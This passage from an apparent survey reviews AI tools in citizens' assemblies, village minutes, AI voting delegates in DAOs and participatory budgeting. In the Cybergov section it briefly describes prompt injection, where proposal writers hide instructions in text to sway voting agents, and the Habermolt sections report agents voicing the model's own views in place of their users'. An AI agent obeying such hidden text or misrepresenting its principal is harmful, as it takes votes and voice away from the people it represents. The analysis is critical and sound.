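In Japan, assemblies have used a tool called Cartographer between an expert's talk and the group discussion. Each member answers prompts about what they think and what they don't yet understand, and the group reviews everyone's answers on a shared screen before talking. This should make it harder for the most confident person to steer the discussion. But Shutaro Aoyama, one of the tool's developers, warns that the order of the questions and the wording of the summaries can shape what people think. Chwalisz and colleagues report that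 he calls this danger "ventriloquism with good UX", meaning that well-designed software composes a coherent opinion and the user mistakes it for their own.

Using AI to sort questions for experts is still a proposal. Members of a large assembly ask more questions than an expert can answer. De and colleagues suggested in 2026 that AI could reduce them to a manageable number for people to review. A filter that favours common questions could drop a rare but important one, much as comment-sorting tools can lose rare themes. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026) describes a wider role for AI in a design scenario for a platform called ORBIS. A fictional user uploads a recorded call, and the software returns a transcript and key points, compares the discussion with a meeting agenda, and suggests topics the user hasn't covered.

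DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026) gives the fullest account of AI in a working assembly. Esch-sur-Alzette, a Luxembourg city of 38,000 people, sent out 10,000 invitations in five languages, and 40 residents chosen by lot discussed subjects such as public space, climate change and support for vulnerable people.

At first, the facilitators mixed languages at each table and had bilingual people interpret. This slowed the conversation, and some members hesitated to speak. After the first session, the facilitators seated members by language instead. A phone on each table ran Dembrane, an AI tool that transcribed and analyzed the conversation. Members and facilitators corrected the analysis together, and the software could then translate it for the rest of the assembly. This let one facilitator who didn't speak French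 follow the French-speaking tables.

Dembrane made it easier for the language groups to work separately, but this separation left members who spoke only one language with less direct contact with people at other tables. They learned about much of the discussion there from translated summaries. Members who spoke several languages could move between tables, and human interpreters still translated the plenary presentations. Interpreters can also support a much wider mix of languages if the organiser can pay for them. *Do Multilingual Citizens' Assemblies Work?* (Pope, 2026) describes an EU panel that worked in 24 languages.

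The facilitators in Esch agreed that technology had helped significantly. Their account is useful, but DemocracyNext helped design the assembly, and a co-founder of Dembrane monitored the software in the room. Nobody has published an error rate for the transcripts, translations or summaries. The organisers could estimate one from the members' corrections, although members may overlook omissions. Dembrane doesn't identify speakers, and members could pause the recording. These features protect privacy but prevent anyone from checking whether the summaries left out some people's points more often than others'.

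A better test would compare similar assemblies with and without the tool. Verhasselt (2026), in *Exploring the (e)quality of a multilingual citizens’ assembly*, surveyed and interviewed members of a national assembly in Luxembourg that used three languages without any language support. That assembly could serve as a comparison, but it differed from the one using the tool in much more than software. There appears to be no published evaluation of AI accuracy for the European Citizens' Panels, or for Waves, a project by the British think tank Demos with English councils.

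### Minutes for India's village assemblies

India uses similar software on a far larger scale in gram sabhas, village meetings that are open to all registered voters rather than filled by lottery. The elected village council, or gram panchayat, has to keep minutes, and India's Press Information Bureau describes doing this by hand as slow and often inconsistent. In August 2025, the government launched SabhaSaar, which turns an audio or video recording into structured minutes. The Week's *AI boost for panchayats* (2025) reports that the tool identifies key decisions and action points, and that all 1,194 councils in the state of Tripura were to use it first.

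Use grew quickly, from 12,667 councils at the first meetings in August to 77,198 on 2 October and 92,034 by 28 November, according to a minister's reply to parliament cited by Construction World. Tech Observer (2026) put the total at 115,115 by 4 February 2026, or about 43% of all village councils. But these figures count any council that has generated minutes with the tool, whether once or at every meeting.

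Use of the software also doesn't show that its minutes are accurate. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, calls them "unbiased, and accurate" but gives no accuracy figure, and no independent test appears to have been published. Errors seem likely in at least some places, since the software transcribes more than a dozen languages, often from large meetings where people may interrupt one another.

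Officials can edit the draft before approving it, which should catch some mistakes. But a gram sabha is also where villagers question their council, so officials may be editing the record of complaints about their own work. In Esch, the people who had spoken helped correct the record. Indian villages could add a similar safeguard by reading the draft aloud before the meeting ends, or by keeping the recording so that residents can compare it with the minutes.

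Absent villagers can learn from good minutes what their neighbours decided, but minutes don't bring more people to the meeting. A national study of about 7,790 respondents in around 400 village councils found low turnout at gram sabhas, according to IANS's *NITI Aayog set to release report on strengthening Gram Sabha participation* (2026). The study examined possible causes such as poor awareness, weak communication and how well institutions respond to residents, and software that only writes minutes does little to address them.

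### Tracing ideas through the transcripts

Minutes and final recommendations leave out most of what people say in an assembly. In *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025) used language models to find out which ideas disappeared during deliberation. They ran a three-day assembly as a field pilot, in which 19 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) discussed how to make the campus more sustainable. The students drafted 29 recommendations, and the 16 that won the required 80% approval went to the university's sustainability office.

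Every participant wore a microphone, which produced more than 40 hours of audio and 34 transcripts with 6,300 speaking turns. After the assembly, OpenAI's o3-mini model went through the transcripts ten turns at a time and extracted 488 suggestions. A second model then turned each suggestion and recommendation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers measured how close two texts were by their cosine similarity,

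similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

where *u* and *v* are the two embeddings. The value is close to 1 when the texts have similar meanings. The researchers selected the 100 suggestions that were furthest from any recommendation and sorted them by hand.

Of these 100, 54 proposed something concrete. Existing recommendations already covered 33 of the 54, so a large distance was a poor sign that an idea was missing. The other 21 included many duplicates and contained 13 separate ideas, including smaller portions in dining halls, year-round reusable tableware and a $600 parking fee each semester.

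Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that the gaps mostly reflected healthy deliberation, but that a few viable ideas were lost. The 13 ideas came from 11 students and from every stage of the process, so the group had not simply ignored one person or forgotten the first day. The transcripts could not show why the ideas had disappeared.

The count of 13 is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers decided which ideas were viable without asking the students whether they would have wanted them. Some of the ideas also come largely from the model's paraphrasing, although the researchers had told it not to turn descriptions into proposals. One student mentioned having heard criticism of the waste from MIT's research, and the model turned this into a proposal that MIT should prioritise the problem. Another idea, that MIT should run TikTok challenges, came from a three-word remark.

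To validate the extraction, the researchers read some of the conversations in full and revised their instructions twice. They report almost no missed suggestions and a 90% reduction in false ones, though many false ones could remain if the first version produced a lot of them. They also had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet check the output from three conversations, but its response stated that it could not reliably identify missed suggestions without the full transcript. The claim that o3-mini missed almost nothing therefore rests on the researchers' own reading of a subset of the conversations.

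The study also shows that a second model's checks can be too lenient. In another part of the project, o3-mini collected passages meant to show each student's position on a recommendation. Claude rated 57 of 60 passages on selling the university's fossil-fuel investments as correct. In one of the 57, a student asked whether anyone had written something down about "the divestment stuff". Poole-Dayan and colleagues rejected that passage because it expressed no opinion. They revised the instructions again, but didn't publish a comparable error rate for the final version.

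These passages still helped to explain why the divestment proposal passed a preliminary vote on the second day but failed on the third, after seven students withdrew their support. If all 19 students voted, at most 12 (63%) still supported it. An official who saw only the final list might wrongly conclude that the students opposed divestment. The transcripts show that one of the seven had supported divestment as a way to lead by example, then changed position after an expert explained that fossil fuels were a tiny part of the university's investments. Of the other six, three also said they had changed their minds, and three said the wording of the assembly's central question had affected how they voted.

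The researchers suggest turning the method into a live tool that shows members forgotten ideas while they draft. The tool would have to automate the sorting the researchers did by hand, but they advise having people judge which ideas are viable. A simpler use would be to give members the list of dropped ideas before the final vote and let them decide which to revive.

### Practice in deliberating

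Even if a tool found every lost idea, it might do too much of the members' work. Chwalisz and colleagues value assemblies partly as practice, and list seven "deliberative muscles" that members exercise: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

They judge tools using a distinction from the scientist David Krakauer. People who use a complementary tool keep the ability when they stop using it, as people who train with an abacus stay better at arithmetic. A competitive tool leaves them less able. By this test, transcription and translation do members almost no harm, because writing down or translating speech isn't the work that an assembly is meant to exercise. Using AI to write a first summary or filter a list of questions does take away some of that practice, though the benefits may justify the loss. If AI does all the work of making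 sense of a discussion, members get no practice at it.

Their clearest example of the last case is an AI summary given back to the group as "what you said". Even if the summary is accurate, the members haven't decided which ideas belong together or which matter most. One facilitator said this sorting "is the heart of the process". Others said the group lost energy when AI took over the task.

The summaries in Esch are presented as an example of a better approach because members could revise them. But correcting a summary is easier than writing one. Members who only look for mistakes may never ask whether the topics should be organised differently, so even this approach probably gives them less practice than if they sorted the ideas themselves.

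Little measurement supports this argument so far. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly have to reason about a tool's likely effects, and they call for long-term studies to measure them. They cite an experiment in which people who used AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once they lost access to it. People did those tasks individually, so the loss may not carry over to a group that spends several weekends together. One of the paper's four authors runs Dembrane, which the paper discusses favourably.

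Organisers could test the claim by randomly assigning some tables to sort their ideas by hand and others to revise an AI summary, then giving every table a new problem to solve without AI. If the claim is right, the tables that sorted by hand should do better on the new problem. Comparing the quality of the original recommendations would show whether sorting by hand had made them better or worse.

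The number of assemblies also matters. Chwalisz and colleagues count more than 1,000 assemblies and similar processes worldwide. At the OECD's average of 90 members, that is roughly 90,000 people, too few to change how a whole society argues. If AI halved the practice each member got but made assemblies cheap enough to hold three times as many, total practice would rise by half. Nobody knows whether either figure is realistic, but looking at one assembly at a time can't show whether AI would increase or reduce practice overall.

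### Power and access

Some critics think that debating AI tools distracts from two problems with assemblies that better translation or faster summaries don't solve. Authorities can ignore the recommendations, and members take part as individuals, without the parties, unions or movements that could put pressure on a government. The critics call this focus on tools depoliticisation, because it treats a conflict over power as a technical problem that a supplier can fix. They add that a few large companies own most of the AI involved, and so gain a role in another public institution.

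Organisers of the 2023 European Citizens' Panel on virtual worlds gave members headsets so that they could meet as avatars in a virtual European Commission, but the session took place almost entirely by ordinary video call. Critics who observed the panel thought the headsets didn't improve the discussion and made it harder for older and less technical members to take part. They also found the final recommendations very friendly to business. The headsets were clearly a waste of effort, but this episode doesn't show that they influenced the recommendations or that the panel would have had more power without them.

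Those who use AI to widen access reply that a forum's language alone can exclude people. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project that simplifies texts for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. One model marks what makes a sentence difficult, and a larger one rewrites it. For example, a sentence about "life expectancy at birth" becomes one about how long babies born in Scotland were expected to live. The project found that 92% to 96% of sentences in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying, depending on the source and language.

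That figure shows how large the barrier is, but not how many more people would take part if AI removed it. AI may also keep some people away. Sharoff cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially those already sceptical of AI. They were responding to a description rather than a real invitation, so the effect on turnout could be smaller. An organiser could test this by mentioning AI in a random half of the invitations and comparing who accepts.

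Access and power are separate problems, so solving one does not solve the other. Chwalisz and colleagues partly agree with the critics, arguing that spreading assemblies also takes legal frameworks, education and public communication. In Esch, translation helped residents discuss their city across several languages but gave them no authority over what happened next. According to the final report of the Esch-sur-Alzette Citizens' Assembly, members completed seven sessions and submitted their recommendations, leaving the city to review them and respond.

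## Letting agents speak for absent people

Members of a citizens' assembly have to attend, even when software writes the minutes, but AI representatives can act for people who are absent. Researchers have tried such representatives on a public website and tested parts of the idea on old data. Two blockchain-based organisations have let AI agents vote on real proposals.

### How Habermolt works

Habermolt is a field pilot that Low and colleagues described in May 2026. Each user's agent first interviews the user about their values in a casual chat and saves what it learns as free text, called its memory. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences from the memory alone, and the user may not know the deliberation exists. Users can also send their agent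 to a particular topic, in which case it interviews them about that topic first.

The agents can read one another's opinions, and any of them can propose a statement for the whole group. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the software uses the Schulze method to pick the winner. Deliberations have no rounds. When a new statement arrives, the software places it in the middle of each existing ranking and recalculates the winner. The statement stays in that position until the agents next run.

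Users can change the memory, an opinion, a ranking or a statement at any time, and the software then recalculates the result. Each week they also get an email showing the recent action by their agent that a language model picked as most likely to misrepresent them.

By May 2026, the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 opinions per agent.

The agent's interview questions have a lot of influence over the views it records. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys, 2026) gives the example of a parent asked about banning social media for children under 15. Asking about children's mental health pushes the parent towards a ban, while asking whether the state should control what teenagers do online pushes the same parent against it.

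### How much of the user reaches the opinion

Low and colleagues had no direct measure of whether an opinion was faithful, so they used cosine similarity, as in the study of the MIT assembly, to measure how alike the opinions in each deliberation were. If agents draw on different people, their opinions should differ.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
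| From memory, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent that the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had what the researchers call a substantial memory, but this meant only 200 characters or more, about two sentences. Agents with more text about their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like the others (a correlation of 0.15).

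The researchers suspect that the model's own view of a topic takes the place of the user's. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and users chose whether to have one, so they may have picked topics where they had unusual views. The identical openings may also have a simpler cause. Habermolt instructs the agent to state a position as a clear claim in the first sentence, and many clear claims about the same question will start the same way.

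Tests on invented people point in the same direction, though. In part of *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, the researchers gave current models detailed profiles of fictional Koreans and had the models answer national survey questions for them. On one questionnaire, the models chose the same pair of options for two profiles of the same sex, age group, education level and region 46% to 47% of the time. Two real respondents with the same traits chose the same pair only 4% to 8% of the time.

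### Statements that agents recognise and statements that officials can use

A group statement should reflect the participants' views and be specific enough to act on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing one from the opinions in ten deliberations. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as judges. A judge read each agent's memory and opinion, then chose between the method's statement and a baseline that a single model had written from all the opinions. The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

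| Method | Preferred to baseline (GPT judge) | Preferred to baseline (Claude judge) | Actionable (GPT judge) | Actionable (Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Habermolt's own process | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model told to "be specific" | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The researchers conclude that the two goals conflict, because wording that suits everyone tends to be generic, while a statement that names an institution and a deadline will lose some supporters. The reasoning is sensible, and Habermolt's winners do score poorly on action. A score of 2 on the judges' scale means that a statement gives a direction without specifics.

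However, the size of the conflict depends almost entirely on which judge is right. The specific statements won 26% of comparisons with the baseline when GPT was the judge, but 87% when Claude was. On Claude's scores, a designer who switched from Habermolt's process to the specific statements would lose very little recognition and gain a lot of detail. The paper's main chart averages the two judges' results for the specific method to about 0.57, which is far from either result.

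Both judges also relied on what the agents had written. If an agent had its user's opinion wrong, a judge would favour the statement that matched the wrong opinion. In these tests, researchers never asked users whether an opinion or a final statement represented them. They could do this with little effort by showing users two unlabelled opinions, one written from memory and one after an interview, and asking which was closer to their own.

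### Why so few users correct their agents

Habermolt relies on users to catch mistakes. Of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Low and Duys think people don't bother to check when the outcome won't change anything. They now consider it at least as hard to get users to return as to represent them.

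The few corrections users made show what agents can get wrong. Low and colleagues recorded 12 exchanges in which users told their agent what to fix, and nine ended with a saved change. About half of the complaints followed an email highlighting risky actions, so they aren't typical of all opinions. Users often toned down claims, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a consideration the agent had left out or asked for simpler language.

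Habermolt's instructions may have caused some of these errors. To prevent bland opinions, they forbid the agent to use "however" or present both sides. The agent is therefore likely to state a user's qualified view without the qualifications, and several of the corrections put them back.

Asking the agent to rewrite didn't always work. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent accepted the point in its new version but still argued for world government, and the user gave up. Even a successful correction can update the agent's memory for future deliberations but doesn't change what it has already said in similar ones, so the users with the most active agents have the most to fix by hand.

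### A standard based on the outcome

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a formal test of a good representative. An agent doesn't have to copy a person's words, since much of anyone's style has no effect on a decision. It should instead lead the group to an equivalent outcome to the one it would have reached if the person had taken part. They measure the shortfall as

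*D* = max *L*(E[*Q*(*ω*)], E[*Q*(*ω′*)]),

where *ω* is the outcome with the person, *ω′* is the outcome with the agent, *Q* gives the value of an outcome to each participant, and *L* measures the difference between the two expected values. The maximum runs over all the decision procedures and value functions being considered, so one bad result is enough to fail an agent. A perfect representative has a *D* of zero.

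Whether an agent meets the standard depends heavily on the choice of procedures. Suppose seven of ten people support a plan, and one opponent's agent votes for it by mistake. Under simple majority rule the plan passes either way, so the agent meets the standard despite voting against its user's wishes. If the plan needs 80%, the mistaken vote makes it pass, and the agent fails the standard.

Jarrett and colleagues tested agents under one procedure in a simulation that used data from the Habermas Machine experiments. The data covered 1,662 rounds with 2,290 participants in Britain, who worked in groups of three to five. The researchers trained language models on most of these rounds to write the participants' critiques of the draft statements. In the other 330 rounds, they replaced one or all of the real critiques with the models' versions and had the mediator revise the statement again.

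A separate model then predicted how much each person would agree with the new statement. Predicted agreement fell little or not at all with trained agents, even when they replaced the whole group, but it fell significantly with untrained agents.

When agents replaced only one person, a second AI judge found little difference between good and bad agents. The researchers think this is because the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ from the rest. The majority vote has the same weakness. An agent can therefore meet the standard because the procedure would have ignored the person anyway.

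Individual critiques also varied in quality. One participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people away. The critique from the larger trained model, with 30 billion parameters, included that concern. The critique from the smaller one, with 1 billion, only expressed agreement and praised the draft for capturing "the nuances of the issue well".

This was an easier task than Habermolt's, because the agents had the person's own written opinion on the same question and only had to react to a draft. The study also measured success by a model's prediction rather than by people's approval. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the strongest basis for judging a representative. They built their agents to help test decision procedures and don't recommend them as substitutes for people.

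### Predicting policy choices in Brazil

The largest obstacle for an AI representative is a question its user has never answered. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* with data from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 policies.

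The researchers trained six language models on data from half of the participants, then used the models to predict the other half's choices. This was a simulation on existing data, so no agent voted for anyone. The best model, Llama 2, was right 76.7% of the time, and three others scored between 69% and 71%. Guessing would score 50%.

The models did better than a "bundle rule" in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule assumes that people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their side of politics. For left-wing participants who chose one of Lula's policies, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. The models also predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two policies from the same candidate, which the rule can't predict.

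These results are weaker evidence for personal representatives than they seem. The models' only information about a test participant was traits such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning. Two people with the same traits would get the same predictions, however much they disagreed. A model could also beat the bundle rule without any information about the individual, by learning which policies are popular with almost everyone.

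At 77% accuracy, an agent that made ten such choices for someone would get two or three wrong on average. All six models were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education than for those with one. Some predictions also changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies.

The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The preferences of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the policies' popularity among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for more people raised this to about 75%. That could help a pollster with a small sample, but it doesn't give absent people a say. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for full use as voters' agents. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may do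 better.

### Agents with real votes on Arbitrum

AI delegates already vote in some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are online groups whose members vote on rules and spending with digital tokens, usually with one vote per token. Members can delegate their votes to someone else, and a few organisations have delegated some to AI.

The best-documented deployment is at Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Tally's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024), a page from the voting site of Arbitrum's DAO, records that the DAO approved and carried out a delegation to a pool run by the company Event Horizon. The DAO lent the pool the voting power of 7 million tokens for a year, so that people with few tokens could have a meaningful vote. That was about 2% of all delegated voting power, which Dune's *Arbitrum DAO* reports as 320 million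 tokens for March 2025.

By Event Horizon's own count, only 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal in the first six months. In spring 2025, the company replaced direct voting with AI agents, which users could set up in under two minutes by answering a few questions. Within weeks, it reported more than 150 agents, which kept voting until their users told them otherwise.

Each agent had one vote inside the pool, and the majority decided how the whole pool voted, as Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* explains. This meant 94 of the 187 agents could direct all 7 million tokens. Each agent's share was worth about 37,000 tokens that its user didn't own, which gave people a strong reason to create fake accounts. Someone had already done so shortly before the change.

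The company responded with several safeguards:

- It watched for many agents from one internet address, read users' chats with their agents for suspicious similarities, and could freeze suspected fakes.
- Users could see how their agent planned to vote and tell it to vote differently.
- An outside committee held the tokens and could veto the pool's vote.
- The company offered to have the pool abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it.

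The last of these would limit the damage from bad agents, but it would also remove the pool's influence in the votes where representation matters most.

Event Horizon argued that 1,000 agents with 95% accuracy would represent a community better than 10 people voting for themselves. It published no measurement of its agents' accuracy, and the outcome of a vote also depends on which way the errors go. Suppose 550 of 1,000 people oppose a proposal and the 1,000 agents are 90% accurate. If agents for both sides err at the same rate, 540 agents vote against the proposal and it fails. If the agents share a tendency to approve things, all 100 errors could be opponents' agents voting in favor, and the proposal would pass 550 to 450. Agents that run on similar models may well make similar mistakes, as Habermolt's opinions suggest.

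The company also proposed treating continued use as a sign that users were satisfied. Habermolt's experience is a good reason not to, because a user who never corrects an agent may have stopped paying attention.

### Why Arbitrum cut the agents' voting power

In May 2025, another delegate challenged the arrangement. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* pointed out that the pool was the 19th-largest delegate and that members had never approved a move to AI voting. It offered the options of keeping the 7 million tokens, cutting them to 100,000, or ending the delegation.

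Sinkas had posted the proposal for L2BEAT, and most of the delegates who replied wanted to cut or end the delegation. Many liked the idea of AI agents but objected that the company had changed the delegation's purpose without asking. One group of delegates, SEEDGov, asked who controlled the 187 agents when barely 18 people had voted in December. Another, Entropy, had reviewed the data and found low participation and weak protection against fake accounts.

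Some delegates wanted to keep the tokens in use for a different reason. Arbitrum was struggling to reach the minimum turnout for major decisions, and the pool's votes counted towards it. They valued the agents for helping to reach that minimum, regardless of whom the agents represented.

The pool's own members voted 189 to 25 to reduce its power to 100,000 tokens, with three votes for ending the delegation and one abstention. The company had already publicly backed the proposal, and its agents read the forum before voting. It is therefore unclear from the count whether users wanted the cut or their agents had adopted the prevailing opinion in the thread.

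The wider membership also chose 100,000, and the committee began returning the other 6.9 million tokens to the treasury, according to an update in the proposal's forum thread. The decision was mainly about authority, because nobody had shown that the agents voted wrongly. Low and Duys make the same distinction, accepting that learning what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for them.

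The pool continued at the smaller size, but a later draft of Event Horizon's plans focused more on tools to help human delegates make decisions. Those delegates were already taking part, unlike the small token holders the pool was meant to include. A similar concentration could occur elsewhere, since *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that no current DAO enforces a limit on the share of votes AI agents can hold.

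### Cybergov on Polkadot

Polkadot, another blockchain network, has an AI delegate that votes directly. The Web3 Foundation, which supports the network, delegated voting power to Cybergov, which had cast its first vote on the blockchain by September 2025. Cybergov is also a deployment, but it doesn't represent particular people. Three language models assess each proposal under fixed instructions. One prioritises long-term growth, one the treasury and developer activity, and one security and decentralisation.

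In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, the system's developer, Karim, explains that it votes for or against a proposal only if at least two models agree, and otherwise abstains. It also abstains when a proposal relies heavily on linked documents, because their authors could change them later. Subsquare's *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot’s Treasury* records a case on a test network in which all three models abstained. The stated reason for at least one abstention was the proposal's lack of detail.

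Cybergov is much easier to audit than Arbitrum's pool. It runs the models on public servers, publishes their inputs and outputs, and records a digital fingerprint of these files with each vote, so anyone can detect later changes. These records show how the system reached a decision, but not whether the decision was good. Members can publicly ask for a new vote.

Karim argues for using three models because a majority of independent judges is more reliable than one. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The gain is modest, and it shrinks if the models make the same mistakes. Many votes are also about priorities, which have no right answer for a majority to find.

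A simulation in *DAO-AI* (2025) has a similar problem. Its agents' votes matched the final outcomes of past DAO proposals about 93% of the time. This figure measures agreement with the winning side, so an agent representing someone who usually votes with the losing side would score well by voting against that person's wishes.

People who write proposals and forum posts can also manipulate the agents that read them by hiding instructions in ordinary text, an attack known as prompt injection. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated such attacks on AI-written consensus statements and found that the attacks' success varied with the balance of opinion in the group and the attacker's rhetoric. Karim expected some proposal writers to try this on Cybergov, but when he applied for the delegation he had not yet decided how the system should handle it.

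## AI in participatory budgeting

Cities have been more cautious than Arbitrum and Polkadot, and none appears to have let AI agents vote on a public budget. But AI could help with much of the work before a large budget vote, when residents have to write proposals and officials have to check, merge and cost them. In Barcelona's May 2025 vote, for example, 48,796 people cast 211,812 votes and chose 76 projects, according to Barcelona City Council's *Participatory Budgets to transform 76 citizen initiatives into real projects* (2025).

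AI could help with five tasks, but most of the evidence comes from simulations.

| Task | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Helping residents write proposals | Chat agents from the platform company Go Vocal; designs for São Paulo | Deployment with no published evaluation |
| Sorting and merging proposals | A classifier for Brazil's national platform | Development project, not shown to be in live use |
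| Predicting which projects will win | Six past campaigns in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw | Simulation on old data |
| Voting for absent residents | Ballots from Aarau and from students in Zurich | Simulation on old data |
| Designing the counting rule | 617 past elections | Simulation on old data |

### Writing and sorting proposals

Many residents' proposals are too vague for officials to assess. *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (2025) describes this problem in São Paulo, where other proposals run into legal or budgetary obstacles that someone could have spotted earlier. Sousa, Vaz and Machado point out in *Leveraging AI to Enhance Proposal Development in Participatory Budgeting Processes* that proposals often do better with expert guidance. But a city can't give every resident an expert.

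A language model might fill the gap. *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a resident called Ana types "Computer lab for kids". The AI prompts her to explain what problem the lab would solve and what it would need, drafts a proposal, and reports a 70% overlap with a neighbour's request for free Wi-Fi in the same building. The example shows why merging similar proposals needs care. Free Wi-Fi is no use to a child without a computer, and a merged project would cost more, so it could lose a vote that the cheaper proposal would have won alone.

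The clearest report of live use is in *People Powered Gen AI*, a review by Williams, Beery and colleagues, who include researchers and Boston city officials. It lists participatory budgeting among the uses of conversational agents from CitizenLab (now Go Vocal), but has no data on whether they improved anyone's proposal. The review also describes a New York City chatbot that wrongly told business owners that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. A proposal assistant could make the same kind of mistake about what a city is allowed to fund, and a resident might then drop an idea without any official learning of it.

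Sorting tools have a longer history, but there is not much more evidence about them. In 2021, the University of Barcelona described a project to explore AI for budgeting on Decidim, the open-source software that Barcelona uses. A feature requested for Decidim would match proposals with similar meanings, using embeddings like those in the study of the MIT assembly. Researchers have also used Madrid's platform, which runs on the rival software Consul, as a case study for recommending proposals and summarising comments. None of these examples shows that a city relied on the results.

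Such a tool can stall, as one did on Brazil's national platform, which also runs on Decidim. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) follows the development of a classifier there over 15 months. The platform holds more than 60,000 proposals on subjects such as national planning, climate and culture rather than city budget projects, but the sorting problem is much the same.

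The team first let software find topics by itself, then switched to a list of categories that the federal government already used. Managers knew these categories, but the director of the government body that requested the platform called them "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen". The classifier gave each proposal at most two categories, although some belonged in three or four. Experts who reviewed a sample judged the results "still very far off".

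Nobody had agreed how accurate the classifier needed to be or evaluated whether it was useful, and there is no evidence that it ever went live. One obstacle was that the production servers lacked the graphics chips the team had used in the lab. One participant said that AI received less attention once the platform turned to participatory budgeting. The study's first author worked on the classifier, which gave the researchers unusual access but meant he was analysing some of his own decisions.

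### Predicting which projects will win

Officials usually cut the list of proposals before residents vote. Cambridge, Massachusetts, once spent months reducing more than 1,300 proposals to 20. In *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*, Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could help by predicting how many votes each project would get. They used each city's previous campaign to predict the next one, then compared the predictions with the real votes.

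Asking a language model to pick the most popular projects worked about as well as choosing at random. Telling it which projects had won last time made the results worse. Asking it to estimate the votes for one project at a time, then ranking the projects by those estimates, worked better. The most reliable version also included similar projects from the previous campaign, with their costs and votes.

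They measured success with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A random ranking scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Without ties, a score of 0.5 means 75% of pairs are in the right order.

| Campaign | Best older machine-learning method | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toulouse 2024 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
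| Wrocław 2017 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Wrocław 2018 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Warsaw 2022 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Warsaw 2023 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Warsaw 2024 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The language models were right about roughly 70% to 78% of pairs. These scores somewhat overstate the accuracy an organiser could expect, because each comes from the best of six combinations of model and prompt, and an organiser would have to choose one before the vote. The models were GPT-4o mini, which is now old, and the more recent Mistral Large 3.

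Even if the models rank winners well on average, a shortlist would cut any winner they ranked too low. The researchers conclude that a list long enough to keep every winner might be almost as long as the original. In Toulouse, where 72 of 183 projects won, they report that the last winner came between 140th and 164th in the models' rankings, but 131st or 132nd in a random one. These figures would make the models worse than chance, but they probably measure something other than the last winner's place, because a random ranking should put the last of 72 winners in about 181st place (72 × 184/73).

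The test also used only projects that had passed the cities' own shortlisting, so it can't show how the method would handle the infeasible or half-finished proposals that officials most want to remove. Popularity is a poor criterion on its own, since a project that the city has already built would score well. Zambrano and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and recommend using the predictions only as one input to a human review. They also warn that proposers could learn which wording the software scores highly.

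### Two ways to count the same votes

The effect of AI votes depends on how a city counts them. Most cities fund the project with the most votes, then the next, skipping any that no longer fit the budget. The method of equal shares instead divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters' shares can cover the cost.

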